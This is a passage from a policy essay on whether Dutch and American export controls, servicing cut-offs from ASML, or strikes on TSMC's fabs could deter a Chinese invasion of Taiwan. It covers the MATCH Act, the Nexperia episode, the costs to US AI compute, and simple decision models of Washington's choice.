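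Washington can also limit what ASML's American employees do. When it restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A revision a year later exempted many Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, but Washington could withdraw that exemption.

### On the day of an invasion

None of these controls would automatically stop ASML from supporting TSMC when Chinese troops landed. ASML's licences to supply TSMC would still be valid, and both governments would probably want to keep them in force, because TSMC would still hold its fabs and might badly need spare parts.

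That would change if China captured the plants. Export licences generally specify the customer and the intended use, so a licence to supply TSMC would be weak grounds for supplying the Chinese army or whoever it put in charge. EU licences also normally run for no more than two years, so an occupier would eventually need new ones, which Dutch ministers could keep refusing. This makes a cut-off of parts from the Netherlands easier to sustain than it first appears, because a minister who wanted to resume supplies would have to approve them and defend that decision in parliament.

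A complete ban would need new decisions to cover parts and services not yet under export controls, but governments can make these quickly. The United States and the EU imposed sweeping export controls on Russia within two days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips, with immediate effect, by sending the company a letter.

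Trade restrictions tend to come more slowly when territory changes hands without a major war. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, but the United States did not impose a full trade embargo on the peninsula until December. China imposed its national security law on Hong Kong at the end of June 2020, and the Commerce Department did not stop listing the city as a separate destination until late December. If Taiwan surrendered after a blockade, with little fighting, a delay of several months would be quite possible.

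Annexation would also complicate export controls, because applying the rules for China to Hsinchu might seem to concede that Taiwan now belonged to Beijing. Separate rules for Taiwan, like those the United States and the EU wrote for occupied Crimea, would avoid this. Officials could draft them in advance, but there is no public sign that they have.

Export controls can forbid ASML to send a part, but it isn't clear which Dutch or American law would let a government order the company to remotely disable machines its customer owns. The export licence might contain a condition allowing this, as Andrew Buss of IDC speculated, or ASML's contract with TSMC might allow it. Otherwise the Dutch government would need emergency powers or ASML's voluntary cooperation within hours.

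### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. Eleven days later, Republican senators Pete Ricketts and James Risch and Democratic senators Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

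Both bills would give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to the ones Washington wants. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. If the ally still hadn't adopted them, the government would have to apply American controls to the ally's equipment. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines, or restrict how foreign companies use essential components that are already under American jurisdiction. For ASML, that could mean the light sources from San Diego. Any American content would be enough to bring a product under American jurisdiction, instead of the usual 25% threshold.

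The House bill would stop sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned fabs, and end servicing at advanced Chinese fabs and those linked to companies such as SMIC and Huawei. It defines servicing very broadly, to include calibration, diagnosis, software updates, training and even sharing good maintenance practices. Remote work is covered as well as in-person work, so an ASML engineer could not talk a customer at one of these fabs through a repair by telephone.

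Neither bill was written for an invasion, and their definitions might not cover a captured TSMC fab. The House bill defines China to include Hong Kong and Macau but doesn't mention Taiwan, so a fab in Hsinchu would count as in China only if the US government decided that Taiwan had become part of China.

The House bill does offer a way round this. It covers any facility that SMIC, Huawei or certain other Chinese companies own or have ever owned or controlled, wherever it is. The servicing ban would therefore apply if Beijing handed a captured fab to SMIC, but it might not if Beijing kept TSMC as a nominally separate company with new managers. The Senate bill's servicing ban is narrower, because it applies only to fabs in China or another hostile country. A government that wanted to use either law against an occupied Taiwan would have to amend it or rely on its other powers.

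The MATCH Act gained support in the autumn, during a scandal over Nvidia's chips reaching China. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that on 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the act. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Joe Biden, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that this version still presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese fabs.

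As of 9 December Congress had not passed it, although the House could vote within days. If the softened version keeps the 150 days and becomes law before Christmas, the allies' deadline will fall in May 2027.

### How the Dutch responded

Dutch ministers object above all to extraterritorial control, in which one country restricts what foreign companies may sell or service abroad. The foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) quotes him saying that export control works best when "countries cooperate out of conviction". He said the Netherlands was already working closely with the United States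 to keep technology out of the wrong places, and that coercion would make this harder.

By November his language was stronger. On the 26th he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, and complained that Washington still allowed some advanced AI chips to go there while demanding more from its allies. *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes parliament as rallying behind ASML.

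Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements were already in place. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that he promised to do whatever it took to persuade the Americans to drop it, and that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington again on 9 December. The European Commission has sided with the Dutch, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

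If the bill passes anyway, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to work with the EU on limiting the damage, including possible countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, cites Reuters for this but doesn't specify the countermeasures. The EU's two obvious options are its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies from obeying listed foreign laws, and its anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that tries to force a policy change on a member state.

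ASML opposes the bill for commercial reasons. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, and chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, have argued that further limits would make China develop rival machines faster. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, answered that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Both predictions could be right, in which case ASML would eventually lose the Chinese market with or without the bill, and the bill would affect only the timing.

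### How far this applies to a captured fab

The dispute is weak evidence that the Netherlands would refuse to act against China over Taiwan. Sjoerdsma and Jetten were defending the right to make Dutch export decisions in The Hague. They had accepted a ban on EUV sales and several rounds of DUV controls, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government still prefers case-by-case licensing to a blanket ban. A government with those views could refuse a licence to service machines that China had taken by force without contradicting itself.

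ASML's commercial interests would be different too. The MATCH Act would end servicing for paying customers who bought their DUV machines legally. An occupier would be asking ASML to service EUV machines seized from one of its most important customers, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. If ASML refused, it would forgo whatever the occupier offered to pay, but it would not directly lose existing business in China.

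The dispute does show that The Hague cares a great deal about the rest of ASML's trade with China, and Beijing could use that trade as leverage. It could tell ASML to send engineers to Hsinchu or lose its customers in Shanghai and Beijing. In a large war, ASML might already have lost those customers to sanctions, and the threat would be empty. But if a blockade ended in a negotiated surrender, ASML might still have billions of euros in annual sales to protect.

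The dispute may also have influenced what Beijing expects. For eight months Chinese officials have watched an American ally campaign against a servicing ban. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, was in Beijing the day before Sjoerdsma's speech, and he and his Chinese counterpart issued a declaration about keeping in close contact on semiconductors and export controls. Ma's article presents the quarrel as evidence that Washington is sacrificing its allies' interests. If China's leaders conclude that The Hague would not cut off a captured fab, the threat will deter them less, even if they are wrong.

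Dutch officials could correct this impression without accepting the MATCH Act by announcing that the Netherlands would license nothing for a fab seized by force, and that this would be a Dutch decision. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that they had simulated an invasion, so they have presumably thought about it. But a public promise would invite Chinese retaliation in peacetime, which may be why they haven't made one.

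### The Chinese business at stake

NL Times, citing the broadcaster NOS, reports that ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue. The share is falling, and ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026, mostly because AI demand has raised its sales elsewhere. Total sales in the third quarter were a record €11.7 billion.

Estimates of what a servicing ban would cost ASML vary widely. According to IO+, the usual estimate of lost service revenue alone is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Dassen has said that a full ban could reduce ASML's total revenue by 14% to 15%, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion based on 2025 revenue. The higher estimate presumably includes machines that Chinese companies would not buy if ASML couldn't maintain them. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales,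 but thought ASML could replace most of them with sales to other customers, because so many companies want its machines.

If Taiwan's fabs were lost in a war, TSMC's customers would urgently want new ones in the United States, Japan and Europe, and every new leading-edge fab would need EUV machines. ASML might then have more orders than it could fill for years, even with no sales to China. Fabs take years to build, so the financial pressure wouldn't disappear at once, but a Dutch government would depend less on Chinese orders than past revenue figures suggest.

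Beijing has other means of pressure. Its commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law, and IO+ reports that observers expect China to tighten limits on exports of critical raw materials. China also adopted decrees in 2026 that could expose foreign companies to severe penalties for dropping contracts because of another country's sanctions, according to IO+. ASML has offices and staff in China, so those penalties could harm its employees there as well as its profits.

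### What happened with Nexperia

China retaliated against the Netherlands in 2025 over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. On 30 September the Dutch government took power over the company's main decisions under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which it had never used in this way. Ministers feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving its technology and production out of Europe. American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that he would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia was to avoid US trade restrictions.

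China responded within days, banning exports on 4 October from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda had to cut production in North America that month, and European carmakers warned that they might run out of chips. Beijing began to allow some exports after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

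In this case the Dutch government was willing to act quickly, using an extraordinary power against a Chinese owner without waiting for the EU. But it could not hold that position for long once factories in other countries began to stop production, and a cut-off of a captured fab might have to last five or ten years.

An invasion would probably make Europeans more willing to bear such costs. Few voters had heard of Nexperia, whereas a Chinese attack on Taiwan would dominate the news. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments maintained sanctions for years despite a severe rise in energy prices, although several kept buying Russian gas. The Dutch might similarly cut off servicing to an occupied Taiwan but allow some exceptions. Those exceptions would undermine the cutoff, because a few crates of droplet generators could keep a small production line running for months.

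### Could Washington force ASML to comply?

If the Dutch government wavered, Washington could still block American parts, but it would also want to stop ASML from sending Dutch-made parts and helping with repairs. It would claim that authority under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and the Dutch government might reject the claim.

A Dutch court has ordered a company to defy American sanctions before. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American firm, then refused to deliver seismic instruments it had sold to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. The district court in The Hague ruled that the American order did not excuse the refusal and told Sensor to deliver. European governments were openly telling their companies to ignore the sanctions,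 and Reagan lifted them that November.

When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated its blocking statute to forbid European companies from obeying them. Total and Maersk left Iran anyway, because access to American customers and banks was worth much more to them than their business there.

ASML's position is closer to Total's than to Sensor Nederland's, and it depends on the United States more than Total did. It cannot build an EUV machine for any customer without parts from its own factory in San Diego. If Washington threatened to hold back those parts, ASML would risk nearly all its future sales by servicing captured fabs. The Dutch government's plan to ask Washington not to enforce the MATCH Act also suggests that ASML is vulnerable to US pressure, since the government would have less need to ask if it thought ASML could safely ignore the law.

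So Washington could probably stop ASML's official support by itself if it was determined to. It would have more difficulty inside Taiwan, because American law cannot remove the spare parts already there or stop local engineers from working under duress. Dutch consent is valuable even if Washington can manage without it, because smugglers would be harder to catch without Dutch customs officers and investigators, and forcing the Netherlands could damage cooperation on everything else that a long confrontation with China would require.

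### Does a third party make the threat more believable?

McKinney argues that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat of a remote shut-off more credible. He doesn't explain why, but there is a good case for it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a threat that one person would hesitate to carry out becomes more believable if the decision belongs to someone else who is known to have fewer reasons to hold back. The Netherlands has fewer reasons than Taiwan, and Dutch ministers would be out of the invading army's reach.

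But Schelling's remedy works only if the other person's motives are well known. China's leaders cannot be confident that a Dutch cabinet would order the machines shut down, especially after the events of 2026. The cabinet would be deciding about a distant war, perhaps before its larger allies had chosen a side. China could also try to threaten or persuade each additional person whose agreement was needed.

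Having more parties with a veto makes a remote shut-off less likely and a cut-off of servicing more likely. Suppose a shut-off needs ASML, the Dutch government and TSMC to cooperate, and Beijing gives each a 60% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three cooperate is 0.6³, or about 22%. Adding a fourth party with the same odds would reduce it to 13%. McKinney's claim is true of the shut-off threat only if the Dutch can act without waiting for the others, or are much more reliable than Taiwan would be alone.

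Withholding servicing is more robust, because an occupier needs nearly all the irreplaceable suppliers. American droplet generators are useless without a working German laser, and neither helps if nobody can repair the Dutch-built stages. If the American, Dutch and German governments each had an independent 60% chance of maintaining the cut-off for three years, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. One would be enough if each could withhold a critical part. The previous section's worry that many governments would have to keep renewing the cut-off is therefore too pessimistic for parts that only one country can supply. It remains serious for photoresist, ordinary spare parts and anything else China could buy from whichever government gave in first.

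The 94% is too high, though, because the three decisions would not be independent. The allies would probably give way together, as part of a settlement to end the war or restore chip supplies. The United States would have more influence over such a settlement than anyone else, and a strong reason to want one, because American companies depend on TSMC's fabs for most of their AI accelerators. The US government might therefore be the one to press ASML to return to Taiwan.

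## Would the United States give up the fabs that supply its AI chips?

An American president who ordered a strike on Taiwan's fabs would destroy the source of almost every advanced chip in American AI data centres. If Beijing thinks no president would do that, an American threat to do so adds nothing to deterrence. But a president could become more willing during a war, because fabs that American AI companies cannot do without at the start might be making chips for China a year later.

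### How much American AI depends on Taiwan

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips draw, and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031.

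Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in compute equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford's AI research institute. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon, whose chips provide much of the rest. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip usually used as the unit for comparing AI chips.

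The main exception is Huawei, which now relies on SMIC. Even Huawei obtained large numbers of TSMC-made processors through an intermediary, despite American export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames that failure on TSMC's lack of basic due diligence.

TSMC doesn't publish the share of its AI accelerators that comes from Taiwan rather than Arizona, but nearly every new accelerator that an American company buys depends on Taiwan at some stage. TSMC's Arizona plant has made wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips since October 2025, and those wafers still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, David Feith, a former White House technology official, told a forum in Taipei (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

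The United States also depends on Taiwanese companies other than TSMC. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system needs Taiwanese companies for packaging and server assembly. A war could stop these firms from operating even if the fabs survived.

### How long American AI could run on the chips it has

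American data centres would keep working if no more chips came from Taiwan. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that AI accelerators lose value quickly and that more efficient generations replace them. But companies retire old chips because they can buy better ones, and would otherwise keep them until they broke.

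Existing AI chips would probably take years to wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a serious fault each year, and some of those would work again after a restart. The big cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years.

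The chips would also be fairly new when the supply stopped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installed compute grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5).

American companies would lose the growth in their computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than a tenth of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. A company that had planned for 2.5-fold growth a year and received no new chips would have 40% of the compute it had expected after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Chip failures would lower those figures slightly.

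For some uses, raw compute understates the harm of losing new chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew 2.6-fold. Its index of that capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as compute, and companies without new chips would miss improvements in all three.

The leading AI labs would have some room to grow even without new chips, because they use only part of the existing compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. A lab that used a tenth of the country's AI compute could triple its share by outbidding other users. The government could also ration compute fairly easily, since Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But the top labs may use a much larger share within a few years,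 which would leave less for them to take from others.

A cut-off would therefore do little immediate damage to the AI services Americans already use. It would hurt most over two or three years, about as long as Taiwan would need to get one leading-edge line running again after demolition.

### What losing the fabs would cost

Michèle Flournoy objected that blowing up TSMC would cost $2 trillion in the first year and bring manufacturing around the world to a standstill. McKinney replied that an invasion would do enormous damage whatever happened to the fabs. He also thought her objection implied that the United States should keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan, which would "trade peace for semiconductors".

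His first point is right, and it applies to most estimates of this kind. His second point doesn't follow, since someone could oppose destroying the fabs simply because Taiwan might win and keep running them.

Later estimates are much higher than Flournoy's. In a report that Insurance Journal (2026) carried in February, Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. It expected GDP to fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so its loss alone would be about $2 trillion, as much as Flournoy estimated for the whole world.

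The economists combined the damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. They assumed that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. They also assumed that trade between the United States and China would stop, shipping would be disrupted across East Asia, and China would stop exporting its own chips. Factories that use chips would cut output in line with the shortage.

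Most of this would happen even if nobody deliberately damaged a fab, so the $10.6 trillion is the cost of the war. Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a blockade is closer to the cost of losing the chips, because the fabs are intact but little can leave the island. Output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60% in that scenario, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In an earlier version from January 2024, the economists estimated that a blockade would lower American GDP by 3.3%, about half the effect of a war. That would be about $1 trillion a year at today's prices, including some damage from tariffs and markets.

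These figures may be too low for AI. The 62% covers a broader group of chips, while AI accelerators depend almost entirely on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics also warns that a crash in AI shares and investment could add to the American loss. TSMC's ten largest customers were together worth $14 trillion, so a one-third fall in their shares would cost investors nearly $5 trillion.

A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Finviz, which cites the *New York Times*. The association represents American chip companies, which were seeking subsidies for new plants that year, so it had an interest in a large figure.

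ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, cites a US International Trade Commission working paper's estimate that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. A price rise is a reasonable measure of disruption for chips that buyers can get elsewhere at a higher price, but it is of little use for 3-nanometre AI accelerators that only TSMC can make in volume.

### Who holds the fabs, and whether they work

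As long as Taiwan holds the fabs and they supply American companies, the United States has strong reason to protect them. Even a blockaded fab is worth keeping if the blockade might fail, because TSMC could resume shipments within weeks if it did.

But if China captured fabs and got them running, an American official who feared Chinese AI could reasonably want to stop even one small line. The line in the earlier example could supply 75,000 accelerators a month, given enough memory and packaging. If each were a little over twice as powerful as an H100, as Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are, the line would add about 2 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about as much as all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025, if 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of it.

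If the captured fabs stood idle for lack of parts or staff, a strike would achieve very little. It might make sense to guard against a later restart, but the United States could wait for signs of one. Satellite images can show whether a plant is drawing cooling water and receiving deliveries, and chips from it would eventually turn up in products.

Washington would be in the hardest position if China captured the fabs and offered to run them for American customers. Nvidia and Apple would want the chips, and the shortage would be hurting the whole economy. Bombing the fabs would then deprive both countries of chips. A president might, as McKinney feared, accept a deal that would have looked shameful before the war, and Beijing might count on that.

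Others have also compared the fabs to the French fleet. In the Fortune extract from his book *The Chip Age*, Rakesh Kumar writes that many people now consider Britain's attack a model for dealing with TSMC after an invasion. The comparison fits captured fabs reasonably well, since the French ships were no longer fighting on Britain's side when Britain attacked them. It fits poorly if Taiwan still holds the fabs, because Britain would not have sunk the French fleet in May 1940, when the two countries were still fighting together.

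### A model of Washington's choice

The difficult decision comes early in a war, when nobody knows whether Taiwan will hold out. Let r be the chance that it does and keeps its fabs, and W the value to the United States of keeping them. Let u be the chance that China gets captured fabs running, and H the harm to the United States if it does. Destroying the fabs early pays only if

(1 − r)uH > rW

or, rearranged, if

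r < uH / (uH + W)

This is the same test as the earlier one for when to give the order, except that the benefit of keeping the fabs from China is split into u and H. If u is 0.2 and H equals W, early destruction is worthwhile only if the chance of Taiwan holding is below 0.2/1.2, or 1 in 6. If W alone doubles, the threshold falls to 0.2/2.2, or 1 in 11.

All these numbers are illustrative. The table gives the highest chance of Taiwan holding at which early destruction would still pay, for other values.

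| Chance that China gets the fabs running (u) | H is half of W | H equals W | H is twice W | H is five times W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 44% | 62% | 80% |

In the earlier example, an American president faced a loss of 60 and a benefit of 40, which implied a threshold of 40%. If H equals W, u must be about two-thirds to reach that threshold. That is a high estimate for an occupier cut off from all foreign parts.

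Greater American dependence on Taiwan's AI chips raises both W and H, so it does not necessarily make Washington less willing to destroy the fabs. If compute becomes twice as important, American companies lose twice as much without the fabs, and a China that controls them becomes roughly twice as dangerous. The threshold stays at 1 in 6 because it depends only on the ratio of W to H.

Officials disagree about that ratio because they disagree about AI. Those who see it mainly as a profitable industry will put W high, since a chip shortage costs American companies money now, while those who expect it to decide which country is militarily dominant may put H several times higher than W. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* (2025) describes a House hearing where participants took seriously the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence by 2029.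 According to the article, nobody in Washington would have done so ten years earlier. If that view spreads, both a strike and a much greater American effort to defend Taiwan become easier to imagine.

In the model, the two threats also partly compete, because the better a servicing cut-off works, the less reason Washington has to bomb the fabs. An effective cut-off lowers u, since captured machines would be less likely to run for long. If it lowers u from 0.2 to 0.05, with H equal to W, the threshold falls from 17% to 5%.

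That need not weaken deterrence overall, since Beijing cares whether the fabs would stop, not who would stop them. But Beijing cannot simply add the two threats together, because it should take an American strike seriously only if it believes the cut-off would fail.

Waiting is often better still. Let b be the chance that the United States would still be able and willing to destroy the fabs after China had captured them. Striking early then prevents only the harm that a later strike would not have prevented, so the condition becomes

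r < u(1 − b)H / (u(1 − b)H + W)

If u is 0.2, H equals W and b is 0.5, the threshold drops from 1 in 6 to 1 in 11. A president would strike early only if it looked as though waiting would make a strike too late.

Taiwan's chance of holding out depends heavily on what the United States does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 24 war games of an invasion and published the results in 2023. China usually failed to take the island when American forces fought, and succeeded when Taiwan fought alone. Bloomberg Economics similarly thinks China could probably overwhelm Taiwan's own defences, but American intervention could deny it victory.

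If the United States is fighting, r is probably too high for early destruction to make sense. If it is staying out, r may be low enough, but the model leaves out the political damage, the Taiwanese deaths and the danger of escalation, each of which lowers the threshold further. A promise to destroy the fabs at the start of an invasion is therefore hard to believe. Washington could more plausibly promise that China will never run them in peace, because that would let it wait.

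### Would destruction help China in the AI race?

So far the model includes only what the United States would lose or prevent. But China might also gain from the loss of the fabs, even if it never made a chip in them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion could turn America's lead in AI chips into a decisive Chinese advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

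They reason that the West gets its best AI chips from Taiwan, while China has been preparing to do without them. They estimate that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in the whole CHIPS Act, its 2022 law to subsidise domestic production. They conclude that Western AI would suffer much more than Chinese AI if Taiwan's output stopped, and they use this to argue for building fabs at home. But if they are right, China might welcome the destruction of TSMC's plants rather than be deterred by the threat of it.

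They are right about new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia lost its supply from TSMC, Huawei could become the world's largest maker of AI accelerators without increasing its production.

The United States would still keep the chips it had already installed. Suppose the world's AI compute is 100 units when Taiwan's output stops at the end of 2026, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. If compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the world added 60 of those units in the past year. If Nvidia supplied 60% of them, it made 36 units, and Huawei, at 4% of Nvidia's output, made about 1.4. China would need 62 more units to match the United States.

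How long that would take depends on how fast Huawei's output grew:

- **It doubles every year.** China would catch up in the fifth year.
- **It grows by 25% a year.** China would need a little over ten years.

The slower rate comes from another Epoch AI estimate, that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. That would still be growth for Huawei, because if Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 is about 50% more than 4% of it in 2026.

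If a tenth of each side's chips failed each year, China would catch up sooner, after about four years at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. Including China's other chip designers would shorten these estimates, while including any new American supply would lengthen them. Even so, the reversal that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would probably take several years. Epoch AI also finds that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the AI compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

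But a large lead in compute may protect the United States less than one would expect from these numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that people generally believe American AI models are only months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies have stayed that close with about a seventh of the compute, partly by using chips efficiently and, according to their American rivals, by training on the outputs of American models. If American compute stopped growing, Chinese companies might close the remaining gap in models well before they had as much compute.

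### How China's own chip industry would fare

The argument also requires China's fabs to keep working through the war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, predicts that a blockade or broken supply chains would disrupt China's fabs, but that the fabs would be hard to stop without bombing. It predicts that the main effect of a war would be that everyone loses Taiwan's output.

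YMTC kept its lines running after American engineers left, which supports the view that Chinese fabs can survive a partial cut-off. Production of AI accelerators would be harder to sustain because they also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea. China makes far less of it and would have to expand production during a war.

China's economy as a whole looks more vulnerable to a loss of chips than the American economy does. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply, counting each industry's reliance on chips both directly and through its suppliers. Bloomberg Economics and the Semiconductor Industry Association's study also project that Chinese GDP would fall further than American GDP. China depends on exports of phones, cars and electronics, so disrupting the chip supply to slow American AI would badly damage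 its own economy.

By one measure in the Bloomberg Economics estimate, however, a war would hurt China less than other countries. According to Insurance Journal, the economists expect chip shortages to cut manufacturing in chip-using industries by 30% in China, but by 65% to 75% elsewhere. China's manufacturing falls less because the country stops exporting chips and keeps them for its own factories. Its GDP still falls further overall because it loses so much trade.

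American factories would also face shortages of other Chinese goods. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. A Chinese ban on those exports would make it harder for the United States to replace Taiwan's output. Bloomberg Economics did not include the loss of critical minerals in its figures.

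China is also preparing to rely less on TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad. This would reduce K, the harm to China if the fabs stop, much as American export controls do. The article takes the proposed rule as a sign that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its fabs, but the rule would also be a sensible precaution for a government that expected the fabs to be lost in a war.

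### What the reverse danger does to the threat

The advantage over American AI is a separate term in Beijing's choice. Call it G. China would gain G if the fabs were destroyed, but it would also gain G by capturing them and refusing to sell to American companies. An attack that took the island would therefore bring G either way, and the condition for attacking becomes

V + G + F − C − S > q(F + K)

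The threat still discourages an attack, because China would rather have working fabs than ruined ones, but deterring China now takes a higher chance that the fabs stop. In the first section's invented example, China held back if it put that chance at 25/30 or more. If G is 5, China has to be certain (30/30) that the fabs would stop. If G is any higher, even certain destruction would not deter the attack.

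Early destruction could also give China G after a failed invasion. If the United States wrecked the fabs in the first week and Taiwan then held out, China would have lost the war but stopped most of the supply of new chips to American AI companies. China can already wreck the fabs with missiles at any time, but an American promise to destroy them at the first sign of invasion would let China achieve the same result by provoking a false alarm, and the United States would get the blame.

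G is probably small if Beijing sees AI mainly as an industry, because the damage to China's own economy would outweigh it. G would be larger if Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states fearing this would sabotage a rival's AI projects, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Stopping TSMC would slow every American project at once, though it would leave existing data centres running and might come too late to affect a project that already had its chips.

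### Taiwan in a simulated AI race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI, provides some evidence on how people reason about this. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and draw on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

The players form four teams, two for governments, usually the United States and China, and two for technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. In it, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its researchers and compute among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's military, cyber and political strength, and rolls dice for some results. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included experts in AI or AI policy.

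Compute became a source of conflict in most games. In about a third of the most recent ones, it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese team seized TSMC's fabs by force. The seizure set American and other Western AI companies back considerably. In some games it also helped China, when the facilitator ruled that the Chinese team could restart production.

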